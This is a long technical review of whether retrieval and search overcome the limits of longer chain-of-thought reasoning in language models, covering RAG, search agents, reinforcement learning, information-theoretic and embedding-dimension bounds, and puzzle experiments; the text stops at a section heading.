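# Retrieval and Long Chain-of-Thought: Does Search Overcome the Limits of Longer Reasoning?

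## How language models reason at length, retrieve, and learn by reinforcement

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. It answers a question by generating one token at a time and adding each to that text. It can draw on its weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. They store facts and skills learned in training, and the stored facts are called parametric knowledge. The context contains the question, any documents supplied with it, and everything the model has written so far. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, but the context grows with each token.

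After training, a language model can put more effort into a hard question by writing more before it answers, or by retrieving outside text and reading it. Researchers study how much each method helps and whether retrieved text can supply what longer reasoning cannot.

### Chain of thought and test-time scaling

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Early prompts asked only for the answer. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that simple instructions such as "think step-by-step" made models write out intermediate steps, which often improved their arithmetic and logic. The model is still predicting the next token, but each step it writes joins the context, so later predictions can build on it. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct or that they reflect the computation that produced the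 answer.

*Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short chains of thought from long ones by structure as well as length. A short chain goes through a few steps in a line and never goes back. A long chain has room for far more steps, can branch into alternatives, and can return to an earlier step to check and repair it. In practice, "long" means thousands of tokens.

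Test-time scaling means spending more computation on a question after training. One form lengthens a single chain of thought. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) did this with three controls: a "reasoning effort" setting on some commercial models, a budget of thinking tokens on others, and, on open models, appending the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop.

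The other form samples many chains independently and then chooses among their answers. Its natural measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is zero for every k when p is zero. A model that is right one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The correct answer still has to be selected, and a majority vote is the usual way to do this with little extra compute. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) took the majority answer of 21 chains from Google's PaLM-540B and got 33.4% on a set of two-step questions, compared with 29.4% for one chain.

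### Retrieval

A model works closed-book when it answers only from parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights. Producing a fact from the weights is called memory recall. Retrieval gives the model an external collection of documents as well. A program called a retriever scores the documents against a query and returns the top few, which go into the model's context. Older retrievers such as BM25 score documents by the words they share with the query. Dense retrievers turn the query and each document into vectors and rank documents by the inner product of their vectors with the query's.

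Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the standard retrieval design its name, usually shortened to RAG. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, retrieved the best few for each question, and joined them to the question as input for a text generator with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval.

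In that experiment, the system was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, drawing on clues in the passages or on its own weights. A correct answer after a search is therefore weak evidence that the search supplied it.

### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several complete attempts at a training question. Each attempt is called a rollout, or trajectory. If the model can search, the rollout includes every query and result. A program scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable.

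Questions with a known short answer can be scored crudely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gave one point when the final answer exactly matched the reference string and zero otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A lucky guess therefore gets the same score as a well-supported correct answer, and a strict string match would mark "United States" wrong where the reference is "American".

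One of the algorithms they used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. If one of four attempts is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the update makes the right attempt more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The full algorithm also limits the size of each change. If all four attempts fail, every difference is zero and the scores give the update no direction. A closed-book model that never answers a question correctly therefore learns nothing about it from an outcome reward.

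### One question, answered three ways

To answer the question "What is the nationality of the director of *Levity*?", a reader must first identify the director, Ed Solomon, and then find his nationality. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, call such a linking entity the bridge entity.

Without retrieval, the model must recall two facts from memory and combine them. Writing down the bridge, the intermediate answer that links the two facts, helps a great deal. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on pairs of facts they already knew, without letting them write any steps. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. With a chain of thought, success was much higher and varied less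 with the type of bridge.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same shortfall in other recent models and calls it the "compositionality gap", meaning that a model gets each half right but the whole wrong. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts scored at chance on the combined questions without a written chain of thought and did well with one. Written reasoning therefore helps even without search. But if the model's weights don't encode the director of *Levity*, the chain has to contain a guess or an admission of ignorance at that point.

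A single retrieval uses the question as the query. The film's page should rank high because the question contains its title, but the director's biography has much less in common with the question. In a run printed in *LLMs Know What They Need* (2024), the question compares *Levity* with another film, and the passage that gives the director's nationality begins "Edward James Solomon (born September 15, 1960) is an American filmmaker", which doesn't mention the film's title. A single retrieval may well find the director's name but not his nationality, which the model would then have to recall from memory.

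Some film pages mention the director's nationality, and then one retrieval is enough. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) excluded such cases in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* by requiring that the first paragraph for each bridge question mention the bridge entity and not contain the answer.

The third way is to interleave retrieval with reasoning. A search agent is a model that alternates between reasoning, querying and reading until it answers. In the *Levity* run, one query is "Who directed the film Levity?", and after the search returns Solomon's name, a later one is "What is the nationality of Ed Solomon, the director of the film 'Levity'?" The question does not contain Solomon's name. Before the first result arrives, the model can get the name only from its weights, so a model that does not already know the director would have to guess.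 Sending twenty queries at once does not solve this, because all twenty would be written without the name.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit of this ordering in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*. Their method, IRCoT, uses the question as its first query and then the latest sentence of the chain of thought. With GPT-3 and a cap of 15 paragraphs, it found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single retrieval did, across four datasets. Answer scores rose by 7 to 13 points on three of them. On the fourth, retrieval improved by 21 points but answer scores did not improve. GPT-3 scored about as well there without retrieved paragraphs, probably because it had already learned the relevant facts.

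A search agent can fail on *Levity* because its searches never return Solomon's biography, which is a retrieval gap, or because it answers wrongly even with the biography, which is a utilization gap. These failures can't be told apart from the wrong answer alone. Distinguishing them requires a record of the documents the searches returned and a list of the relevant ones. An agent's evidence recall is the share of the relevant documents that its searches have returned.

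### Three limits that share a name

Writers on long reasoning use "limit" for at least three different things, and search bears on each of them differently.

The simplest limit on longer reasoning is missing information. A person's birthday does not follow from other facts, so a model that has not stored it cannot infer it. Such a question is information-limited, and Zhao and colleagues prove a bound to this effect for longer reasoning by a fixed model. If neither the answer nor a set of facts from which it follows is in the weights or the context, the context has to change, and search is one way to change it.

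Too little serial computation is nearly the reverse case. The product of two twenty-digit numbers, for example, is fully determined by the question but still has to be worked out. Such a question is compute-limited. A network does a bounded amount of computation for each token it writes, so an answer that needs many dependent steps may not fit into one prediction. The survey by Chen and colleagues reports a mathematical result that models of fixed size cannot give accurate numerical answers beyond certain limits, and that more reasoning steps extend those limits. The main considerations are how many dependent steps the question takes and whether the chain has room for them. A longer chain is the remedy here, and search does little unless somebody has already published the result.

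Errors can also build up along the chain. If every step were correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps would be free of error only 37% of the time. Real models, however, can go back and correct themselves. The evidence is divided on whether a model makes mistakes faster than it corrects them as the chain grows. Some studies in the same survey find that accuracy rises with length up to a threshold and then falls, while others find no clear relation.

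*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how one gap in knowledge can cause errors throughout a chain of reasoning. It also reports that one open reasoning model used the word "perhaps" more than 30 times per chain, on average, when answering hard science questions. Search can remove some of these errors, though it introduces others. Yao and colleagues manually examined samples of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of plain chain of thought and none of the failures with search. With search, however, 47% of failures were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck in a loop, and 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. Over the full set of two-step questions, search was slightly less accurate than plain chain of thought, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

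In the film example, two of these limits can produce the same output, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. A model that answers "Canadian" may have guessed the nationality because it had not stored who the director was. Or it may have known the director but written the wrong name by mistake, then correctly recalled that other person's nationality.

### From one retrieval to trained search

RAG in 2020 retrieved using only the input. In 2022, ReAct and IRCoT prompted models to alternate between reasoning and retrieval, without changing their weights. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 then learned to write long chains through reinforcement learning. In the same month, Li and colleagues added prompted search to those long chains. Their system pauses the chain when the model writes a query, and a separate pass condenses the retrieved pages before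 they enter the reasoning. From March 2025, researchers trained the searching itself with reinforcement learning, and Search-R1 was among the first examples. WebGPT, a 2021 system from OpenAI, had already learned to browse from human demonstrations and reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts the field partly by whether search is prompted or learned in post-training.

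### Four tests

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Each response is graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered incorrectly, and declined questions count separately as abstentions. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly but only 36.1% incorrectly because it declined far more often. A cleaned successor, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), is meant to measure the parametric knowledge of models without tools.

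HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. In a sample of 100 from the harder questions kept for evaluation, 42% needed a bridge entity. Not every question takes two steps, and Yang and colleagues set aside some 18,000 training questions as mostly answerable from one paragraph.

BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web but easy to check once found. Agents normally answer them using a live search engine, whose pages and rankings change over time, and nobody can say which documents an agent should have found.

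*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents. For each question, human annotators marked an average of 6.1 evidence documents, of which an average of 2.9 are gold documents, which contain the final answer. The rest of the corpus is mostly distractors, which the team collected by searching Google for simpler versions of the questions. Because the corpus is fixed, researchers can change one component, such as the retriever, and measure the effect. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25 and 70.1% with a strong dense retriever, and it needed fewer searches with the dense retriever.

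The selection probably biases the test slightly toward questions whose evidence can be found. The team started from web pages that OpenAI's o3 model found when it already had the answer, and dropped questions if o3 gave no usable evidence, a page would not download, or annotators could not complete the evidence. That left 830 questions. For studies of search behaviour, the relevance labels outweigh this drawback. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses BrowseComp-Plus as its only benchmark because its analysis needs relevance judgments for each question and document. The test was still in use in November 2026, when *CORE* (2026) ran all 830 questions alongside a newer variant, in which 57 questions have their evidence in a general web corpus of 400 billion tokens.

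## What proofs say about longer reasoning and about retrieval

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take in one prediction. This limit is the same for a question of ten words as for one of ten thousand. A chain of thought relaxes it, because the model makes another pass through all the layers for each token it writes. Several proofs show which problems need the extra passes.

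### What extra steps make possible

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of instructions, each rearranging the cups. A model can find the final order by writing down the order after each instruction, so that each step needs only the previous order and the next instruction. Without intermediate steps, the model has to combine the whole list in a fixed number of layers.

Circuit complexity measures a problem's difficulty by the size (number of gates) and depth (longest path from input to output) of the logic circuits needed to solve it. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. These circuits may include gates that take a majority vote of many inputs. Earlier work showed that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The cups problem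 is among the hardest in NC1, a class whose circuits may deepen with the logarithm of the input length. Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, but *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture that they do as "widely believed". If it is true, no fixed-depth transformer can track the cups through lists of every length in a single prediction.

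TC0 contains sorting and integer multiplication, so multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is compute-limited but not inherently serial. Circuit depth therefore gives no reason for a transformer to need a long chain of thought to do it. Trained models may still do better with written steps, because training is not guaranteed to find weights that do the multiplication in parallel.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved early results of this kind in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. According to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), a constant-depth transformer cannot directly solve certain mathematical problems, such as linear equations, but it can solve them with a chain of thought, using a polynomial amount of computation.

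*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how long the chain has to be. For an input of n tokens, a chain of about log n steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem on which it would help. A chain whose length is proportional to n is enough for the cups, and for any other problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve while reading its input once. With about n² steps, a transformer can decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. A chain of t steps can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and a Turing machine can reproduce any t-step chain in roughly t² + n² steps,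 so a transformer with a long chain can solve the same problems as an ordinary program.

Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's arithmetic grow slowly with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) held it constant, which is closer to real hardware that uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Without a chain, this transformer is weaker than Merrill and Sabharwal's and cannot take a majority vote over inputs of every length. With a chain of T steps, it can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can compute. You can think of the chain as writing out the value of one gate after another.

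Li and colleagues also trained transformers on synthetic versions of such problems, including composing permutations (the cups), repeatedly squaring a number and evaluating a circuit. Models with a chain of thought succeeded once they had more than a few layers, while models without one needed many layers or failed altogether.

These theorems show what some setting of the weights could do, but not whether training finds that setting. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also idealise attention, the mechanism by which a layer combines information from different positions. Their version spreads attention evenly over the positions it selects and ignores all others. They change two smaller details of the standard architecture too, but their upper limits hold with or without those two changes. The constructed chains never contain a wrong step, so errors don't build up as they do in real chains.

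Changing a proof's assumptions can reverse its result. One example is parity, or whether a string contains an even number of ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites Hahn's 2020 proof that transformers cannot compute parity with "hard" attention, where each attention head reads only its best-matching position. Li and colleagues point out that a constant-depth transformer can compute parity if its precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that one layer is enough in practice.

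*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that written steps helped on benchmarks it classes with the hardest polynomial-time problems but not on those it places in TC0, which agrees with the theory. The classification is weak, however, because a complexity class describes how a problem behaves as its input grows. It is unclear what would grow in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions to which the paper assigns a parity-type problem.

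### The most a fixed model can extract

In each of these theorems, the input contains all the information needed to solve the problem. The instructions determine where the cups end up, so the answer can be worked out from them. A question about a stranger's birthday doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. Zhao and colleagues model such questions as arbitrary facts. Each question has a finite list of m candidate answers, the true answer A is equally likely to be any of them, and the answers to different questions are independent. Learning other people's birthdays therefore doesn't help answer a question about this stranger's.

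Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A birthday chosen uniformly from 365 days has log₂ 365 ≈ 8.51 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information I(A; X) is the average number of bits by which observing X reduces the uncertainty about A. The trained model counts as an observation here because its weights depend on the training data, which may have contained the birthday. I(A; model) can therefore be anything from 0 to 8.51 bits.

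Suppose a procedure queries the fixed model k times and then gives an answer. Each query may depend on all earlier responses, and the procedure may also read the model's token probabilities. This covers one long chain of thought, a majority vote over many chains, and a model that criticises its own drafts. The transcript is the record of queries and responses.

The procedure picks each query from the question and the transcript so far. The response then depends only on the model and the query. Neither step consults the true birthday, so whatever the transcript reveals about it must have come through the weights. This gives a chain in which each item depends on the truth only through the item before it:

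truth → trained model → transcript → answer

The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem about such chains: information about the starting point can shrink from one link to the next but never grow. Hence

I(A; answer) ≤ I(A; transcript) ≤ I(A; model).

The ceiling doesn't depend on the number of queries, k, so a hundred times more reasoning may bring the answer closer to the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling.

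An inequality due to the information theorist Robert Fano turns the ceiling into an error rate. Let P be the probability of a wrong answer, and ask how much uncertainty about the truth can remain once the answer is known. Whether the answer is right accounts for at most 1 bit. If it is right, nothing else remains. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, the truth could still be any of the m candidates, which is at most log₂ m bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + P log₂ m. It also equals log₂ m − I(A; answer), by the definition of mutual information. Combining the two and using the ceiling gives

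P ≥ 1 − (I(A; model) + 1) / log₂ m.

If the weights store nothing about a birthday, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/8.51, or 88%. If they store 3 bits, it is at least 1 − 4/8.51, or 53%. If they store all 8.51 bits, the bound is negative, so it doesn't constrain the error rate.

The bound is loose. A blind guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time, well above the bound's 88%. Most of the gap arises because the formula allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the answer is right. A blind guess is almost certainly wrong, so that uncertainty is actually close to zero bits. For a yes-or-no question, the formula gives a minimum error of zero even when the model has no information, although a random guess is wrong half the time.

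There is little slack of this kind at 3 bits per birthday, but accuracy depends heavily on what the bits encode. If they narrow every birthday to the right eighth of the year, about 46 days remain possible and the best guess is wrong 98% of the time. A model that has stored 35% of birthdays exactly and nothing about the rest also holds 3 bits per birthday on average. It is wrong about 65% of the time if it always answers, and never wrong if it declines whenever it has nothing stored. The error rate falls to the 53% minimum only if a model recalls the right birthday 47% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, with no indication of which recollections are right.

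Real answers aren't equally likely either. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for this case, which replaces log₂ m in the numerator with the uncertainty of the actual distribution. For example, the director of a Hollywood film is probably American, so the uncertainty about nationality is small and a model can often guess correctly without having stored the fact.

Zhao and colleagues also derive that if a model is allowed to decline to answer, its hallucination rate is at least its answer rate minus the ceiling on its accuracy. For birthdays about which the model has stored nothing, that ceiling is 11.7%. A model that answers 30% of such questions must therefore give wrong answers to at least 18% of all of them. If longer reasoning leads it to answer 60%, that minimum rises to 48%. The theorem does not establish whether longer reasoning makes models answer more often, but Zhao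 and colleagues examined this in 14 models.

The bound does not apply to pass@k, a common measure that gives credit if any of k attempts is correct. The theorem covers procedures that end in a single answer, while picking out the correct attempt requires an answer key, which is outside information. A model that guesses birthdays at random has a pass@365 of 63%, so a rising pass@k on factual questions is poor evidence that a model had the facts stored.

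### Questions that need both information and computation

In these terms, a question is information-limited when I(A; model) is small. Many questions are limited partly by information and partly by compute. Zhao and colleagues write the answer as A = f(c, K), where c is the question, K is the background knowledge it requires, and f is the reasoning that turns K into an answer.

"On what day of the week was the director of *Levity* born?" has this form. K consists of the director's name and date of birth, and f is a short calendar calculation. Given Ed Solomon's date of birth, 15 September 1960, a model can work out that it was a Thursday, and extra steps make an error less likely. If the weights contain neither the name nor the date, the same calculation will produce a weekday just as fluently, but it will be right only about one time in seven.

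The bound also allows longer reasoning to improve pure recall. I(A; model) counts everything in the weights, including facts the model rarely produces when it answers immediately. A chain that mentions Solomon's other films may lead the model to his name. Such a question seems to test knowledge, but it is compute-limited in Zhao and colleagues' sense because the weights already contain the answer.

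### What a retrieved document changes

The proof relies on each response depending only on the model and the query. A search result violates that condition. The text of a biography depends on when its subject was actually born, because its author had some access to the date. Zhao and colleagues therefore put the model and the external source side by side in the chain:

truth → (trained model, external source) → transcript → answer

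With retrieval, the ceiling becomes the combined information in the model and the source. It can't be lower than before, and it reaches the full 8.51 bits if the source contains the birthday. More computation can then help again, because there is more information to extract. Zhao and colleagues tested this by running one model with and without a search tool.

This ceiling is loose because it counts the entire source. The model computes its answer from its weights and the transcript, and the transcript contains only what its queries returned. Applying the same inequality to the weights and transcript lowers the ceiling to the information they hold together. A page that no query returns contributes nothing, however clearly it states the date. If the searches return only a profile that mentions the month, about 30 days remain possible, and a model with no other information will be wrong at least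 29 times in 30, however long it reasons. The failure is a retrieval gap when this ceiling is low, and a utilization gap when the ceiling is high but the answer falls short of it.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on accuracy, so a higher bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. A page with the wrong date, for example, can lead a model to abandon an answer it had remembered correctly, so a search agent can do worse than the same model working closed-book.

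### Proofs that tools save memory

Instead of relying on search, a larger model can store more facts in its weights. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. It treats a fact as a triple of name, attribute and value, such as a person, "birthplace" and a country. An architecture passes the paper's test if, for every possible set of facts, some setting of its weights recalls all of them. Slides under the same title (Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) state the two main theorems informally. The number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts if the model has no tool, but a transformer of fixed size can handle any number of names with a suitable lookup tool.

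Memorising more facts takes more parameters, by a counting argument. Different sets of facts require different weights, so the weights need at least as many possible settings as there are possible sets of facts. The birthdays of a billion people carry 8.51 billion bits. At 16 bits per parameter, storing them takes at least 532 million parameters, even with perfect packing and no capacity left for language. A model with a tool only has to learn to copy the name and attribute into a query and the result into its answer, and this procedure doesn't get longer as the number of people grows.

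In experiments with small models trained from scratch, Odonnat and colleagues measured how large a model had to be to recall at least 95% of the facts. The required size grew linearly with the number of facts for models without a tool, but stopped growing for models with a tool once the database passed a certain size. Models with a tool memorised the facts in small databases. On larger ones they learned a general rule for writing queries, which also worked on databases they had not trained on. Correlated facts took fewer parameters to memorise than independent ones, so linear growth is a worst case.

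Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, apply similar reasoning to arithmetic. A small model has to judge whether a + b = c, with a and b below some limit M. Using a lemma from earlier work on memorisation, they show that a model that does this almost perfectly must store on the order of M³ bits of information about its training data. This is roughly the number of possible equations (about two billion for numbers of up to three digits). If the model has a tool that checks the sum, it doesn't need to store any of this information.

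This lemma is less convincing for arithmetic than it would be for birthdays, because it treats every sum as a separate fact. A model that has learned the short rule for addition needs no table. The paper's own test also suggests this. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters became much less reliable as the number of three-digit numbers in a calculation grew, and running code largely fixed the problem. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed stable without code, although no table could have covered all those longer calculations.

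### Proofs that tools widen what a model can reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, study how tools affect the set of complete attempts a model can produce, which they call its support. They start from Wu and colleagues' theorem that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can change the probability of attempts the original model could already produce, but cannot produce an attempt to which that model gave zero probability. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so Lin and Xu count only attempts whose probability exceeds a small threshold.

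Their proof uses a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input recurs. If a solution has to contain the oracle's output, a model with access to the oracle can get it in one call. A text-only model has to guess, so its probability of writing the same solution is smaller by a factor of 2^m. For large m, that probability falls below any reasonable threshold. The oracle's output is effectively an arbitrary fact, and the argument is closely related to the birthday bound.

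Another theorem is that for any token budget, there is a problem size at which a calculation written out in words no longer fits but a program for it still does. For example, checking ten million numbers one at a time takes a few dozen tokens in Python but many millions in prose.

In an appendix, Lin and Xu informally extend both arguments to search. They argue that a text-only model could reproduce a retrieved snippet only by guessing it token by token. This is true, but a correct answer doesn't require the snippet. A model with almost no chance of writing Solomon's biography word for word still has a very good chance of guessing "American". The token-budget argument also transfers poorly, because their definition of the budget includes whatever a tool returns. A retrieved page therefore uses as many tokens as the same page written from memory. The advantage of search is that the page contains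 information the model lacked, which the earlier bound already describes.

To test the theory, Lin and Xu compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could run Python with a text-only version on 512 hard mathematics problems. The model solved 82% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts with Python and 68% without it. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only with Python and 1.8% only without it. But the Python version had also received additional reinforcement learning, so the gap isn't due to the tool alone. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of search, since the problems state everything needed to solve them.

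### Limits on what a retriever can return

Houliston and colleagues' theorem assumes a tool that looks up an exact name and attribute and never fails. Search agents usually depend on less exact retrievers, often dense ones that represent each text as a single vector, or embedding. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that such a retriever can't return every combination of documents unless its vectors have enough dimensions.

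Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k of them there should be some query that ranks exactly those k at the top. Suppose also that each of the k must beat every other document by a score gap of at least 2γ, to leave room for noise. Two different sets then need query vectors at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of vectors with that spacing fit into d dimensions, at most (1 + 1/γ)^d, and there must be one for each set. So

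d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of size k. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, any pair from a million documents takes at least 12 dimensions, any ten take 52, any hundred take 425 and any thousand take 3,296. Web-scale systems typically keep fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

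These figures imply a serious limit for queries with hundreds of relevant documents, but a mild one for a search agent that reads a handful of results at a time. The formula requires only 23 dimensions for any five of the 100,195 documents in BrowseComp-Plus.

The theorem gives a minimum number of dimensions. To find a more realistic number, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit every pair of documents, without using any text. They needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents, where the formula gives 4. Extending a curve fitted to their results, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions suffice for all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 for about 250 million. These estimates are uncertain because the curve is based on much smaller collections.

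They also built a test in ordinary language, called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, which is always true of exactly two people. The queries cover nearly all the possible pairs among 46 of the people. The leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. When the test was reduced to those 46 people's documents, the models still failed to find all the relevant ones in their top 20 results.

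The theorem doesn't explain this last failure. Twelve dimensions are enough for the 46-document version when the vectors can be set freely, and the tested models had at least 1,024. Weller and colleagues accept that the models must have other weaknesses. Training on similar examples only raised recall in the top ten from near zero to 2.8%, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the failure either. LIMIT is good evidence that current embedding models handle dense combinations badly, but weaker evidence that the dimension bound is the cause.

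### Whether repeated queries or other retrievers escape the bound

The bound limits which sets of documents a single query can return together, but a search agent can send several queries. If all vectors have length 1, a query whose vector matches a document's vector ranks that document first, even in two dimensions, because a vector's inner product is 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other vector. An agent that could write such a query for each document could therefore collect any set of documents, despite the bound on single queries.

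The hard part is then writing the queries. In LIMIT, the question asks for the names of the two people, so an agent can't put them in a query. Asking about one person at a time could take 50,000 queries. Repeated queries help when each result provides words for the next query, as the film's page does for *Levity*. When the relevant documents share only the property in question, an agent still depends on what a single query can return.

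The theorem does not limit other kinds of retriever in the same way, but they have weaknesses of their own. BM25, which matches words, behaves like a retriever with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, and it scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and that of a Qwen3 embedding model by 38.9%. Retrievers that keep several vectors per document did much better than single-vector models on LIMIT but did not solve it. Whether a similar theorem holds for them is an open question.

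A model that reads the query and the documents together has no such restriction. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. Reading everything is impossible with millions of documents, so systems use such models as rerankers, which reorder a list from a retriever that needs less compute. A reranker can move a document from place 80 to place 1 but cannot add one that is missing from the list, and the cap on how much information the returned documents can provide still applies.

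### From worst cases to real questions

Theorems about fixed-depth transformers concern inputs that grow without limit. Real questions have a finite length, and a large enough network can handle any finite set of them in one pass. None of these proofs gives the number of reasoning tokens a particular model needs for a particular question. Weller and colleagues likewise prove that some combinations of documents cannot be retrieved, but they cannot tell in advance which ones, and users may rarely ask for them.

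The birthday bound has a similar weakness, because real facts are rarely arbitrary. A surname is evidence of nationality, a job title is evidence of age, and a question often contains clues its writer didn't notice. These clues reduce the uncertainty before the model recalls anything. Only data can settle how many real questions are close to the arbitrary case.

Nobody can read I(A; model) off the weights of a large model either, but rearranging Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on it from accuracy. A model that names the right birthday 60% of the time, across many people, must hold at least 0.6 × 8.51 − 1 = 4.1 bits per birthday on average. Wrong answers give no upper bound, because the model may have stored the birthday but failed to produce it, in which case longer reasoning could still help.

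## Experiments with longer reasoning on mathematics and puzzles

Longer reasoning is most likely to help on a puzzle whose rules are all in the prompt. The solver needs enough correct steps but no outside facts, so the bound on missing information does not apply. If accuracy still stops rising as chains grow, the cause must be how much the model computes or how often it makes mistakes.

### Puzzles of adjustable size

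In June 2025, a team at Apple published a test of this kind that caused a public dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger or smaller without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

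The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

The models without thinking did as well or better on small puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large puzzles, whatever the token budget. Near the point of collapse, the thinking models also began to write less, although most runs were far below the token limit. This drop in length was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

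Claude's chains of thought on Tower of Hanoi also changed with the number of disks. With up to four disks, a correct solution tended to appear early, and the model then considered wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later candidate solutions were slightly better than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were right at any point in the chain. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental limit on how far they can scale their thinking.

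### Which failures the set-up caused

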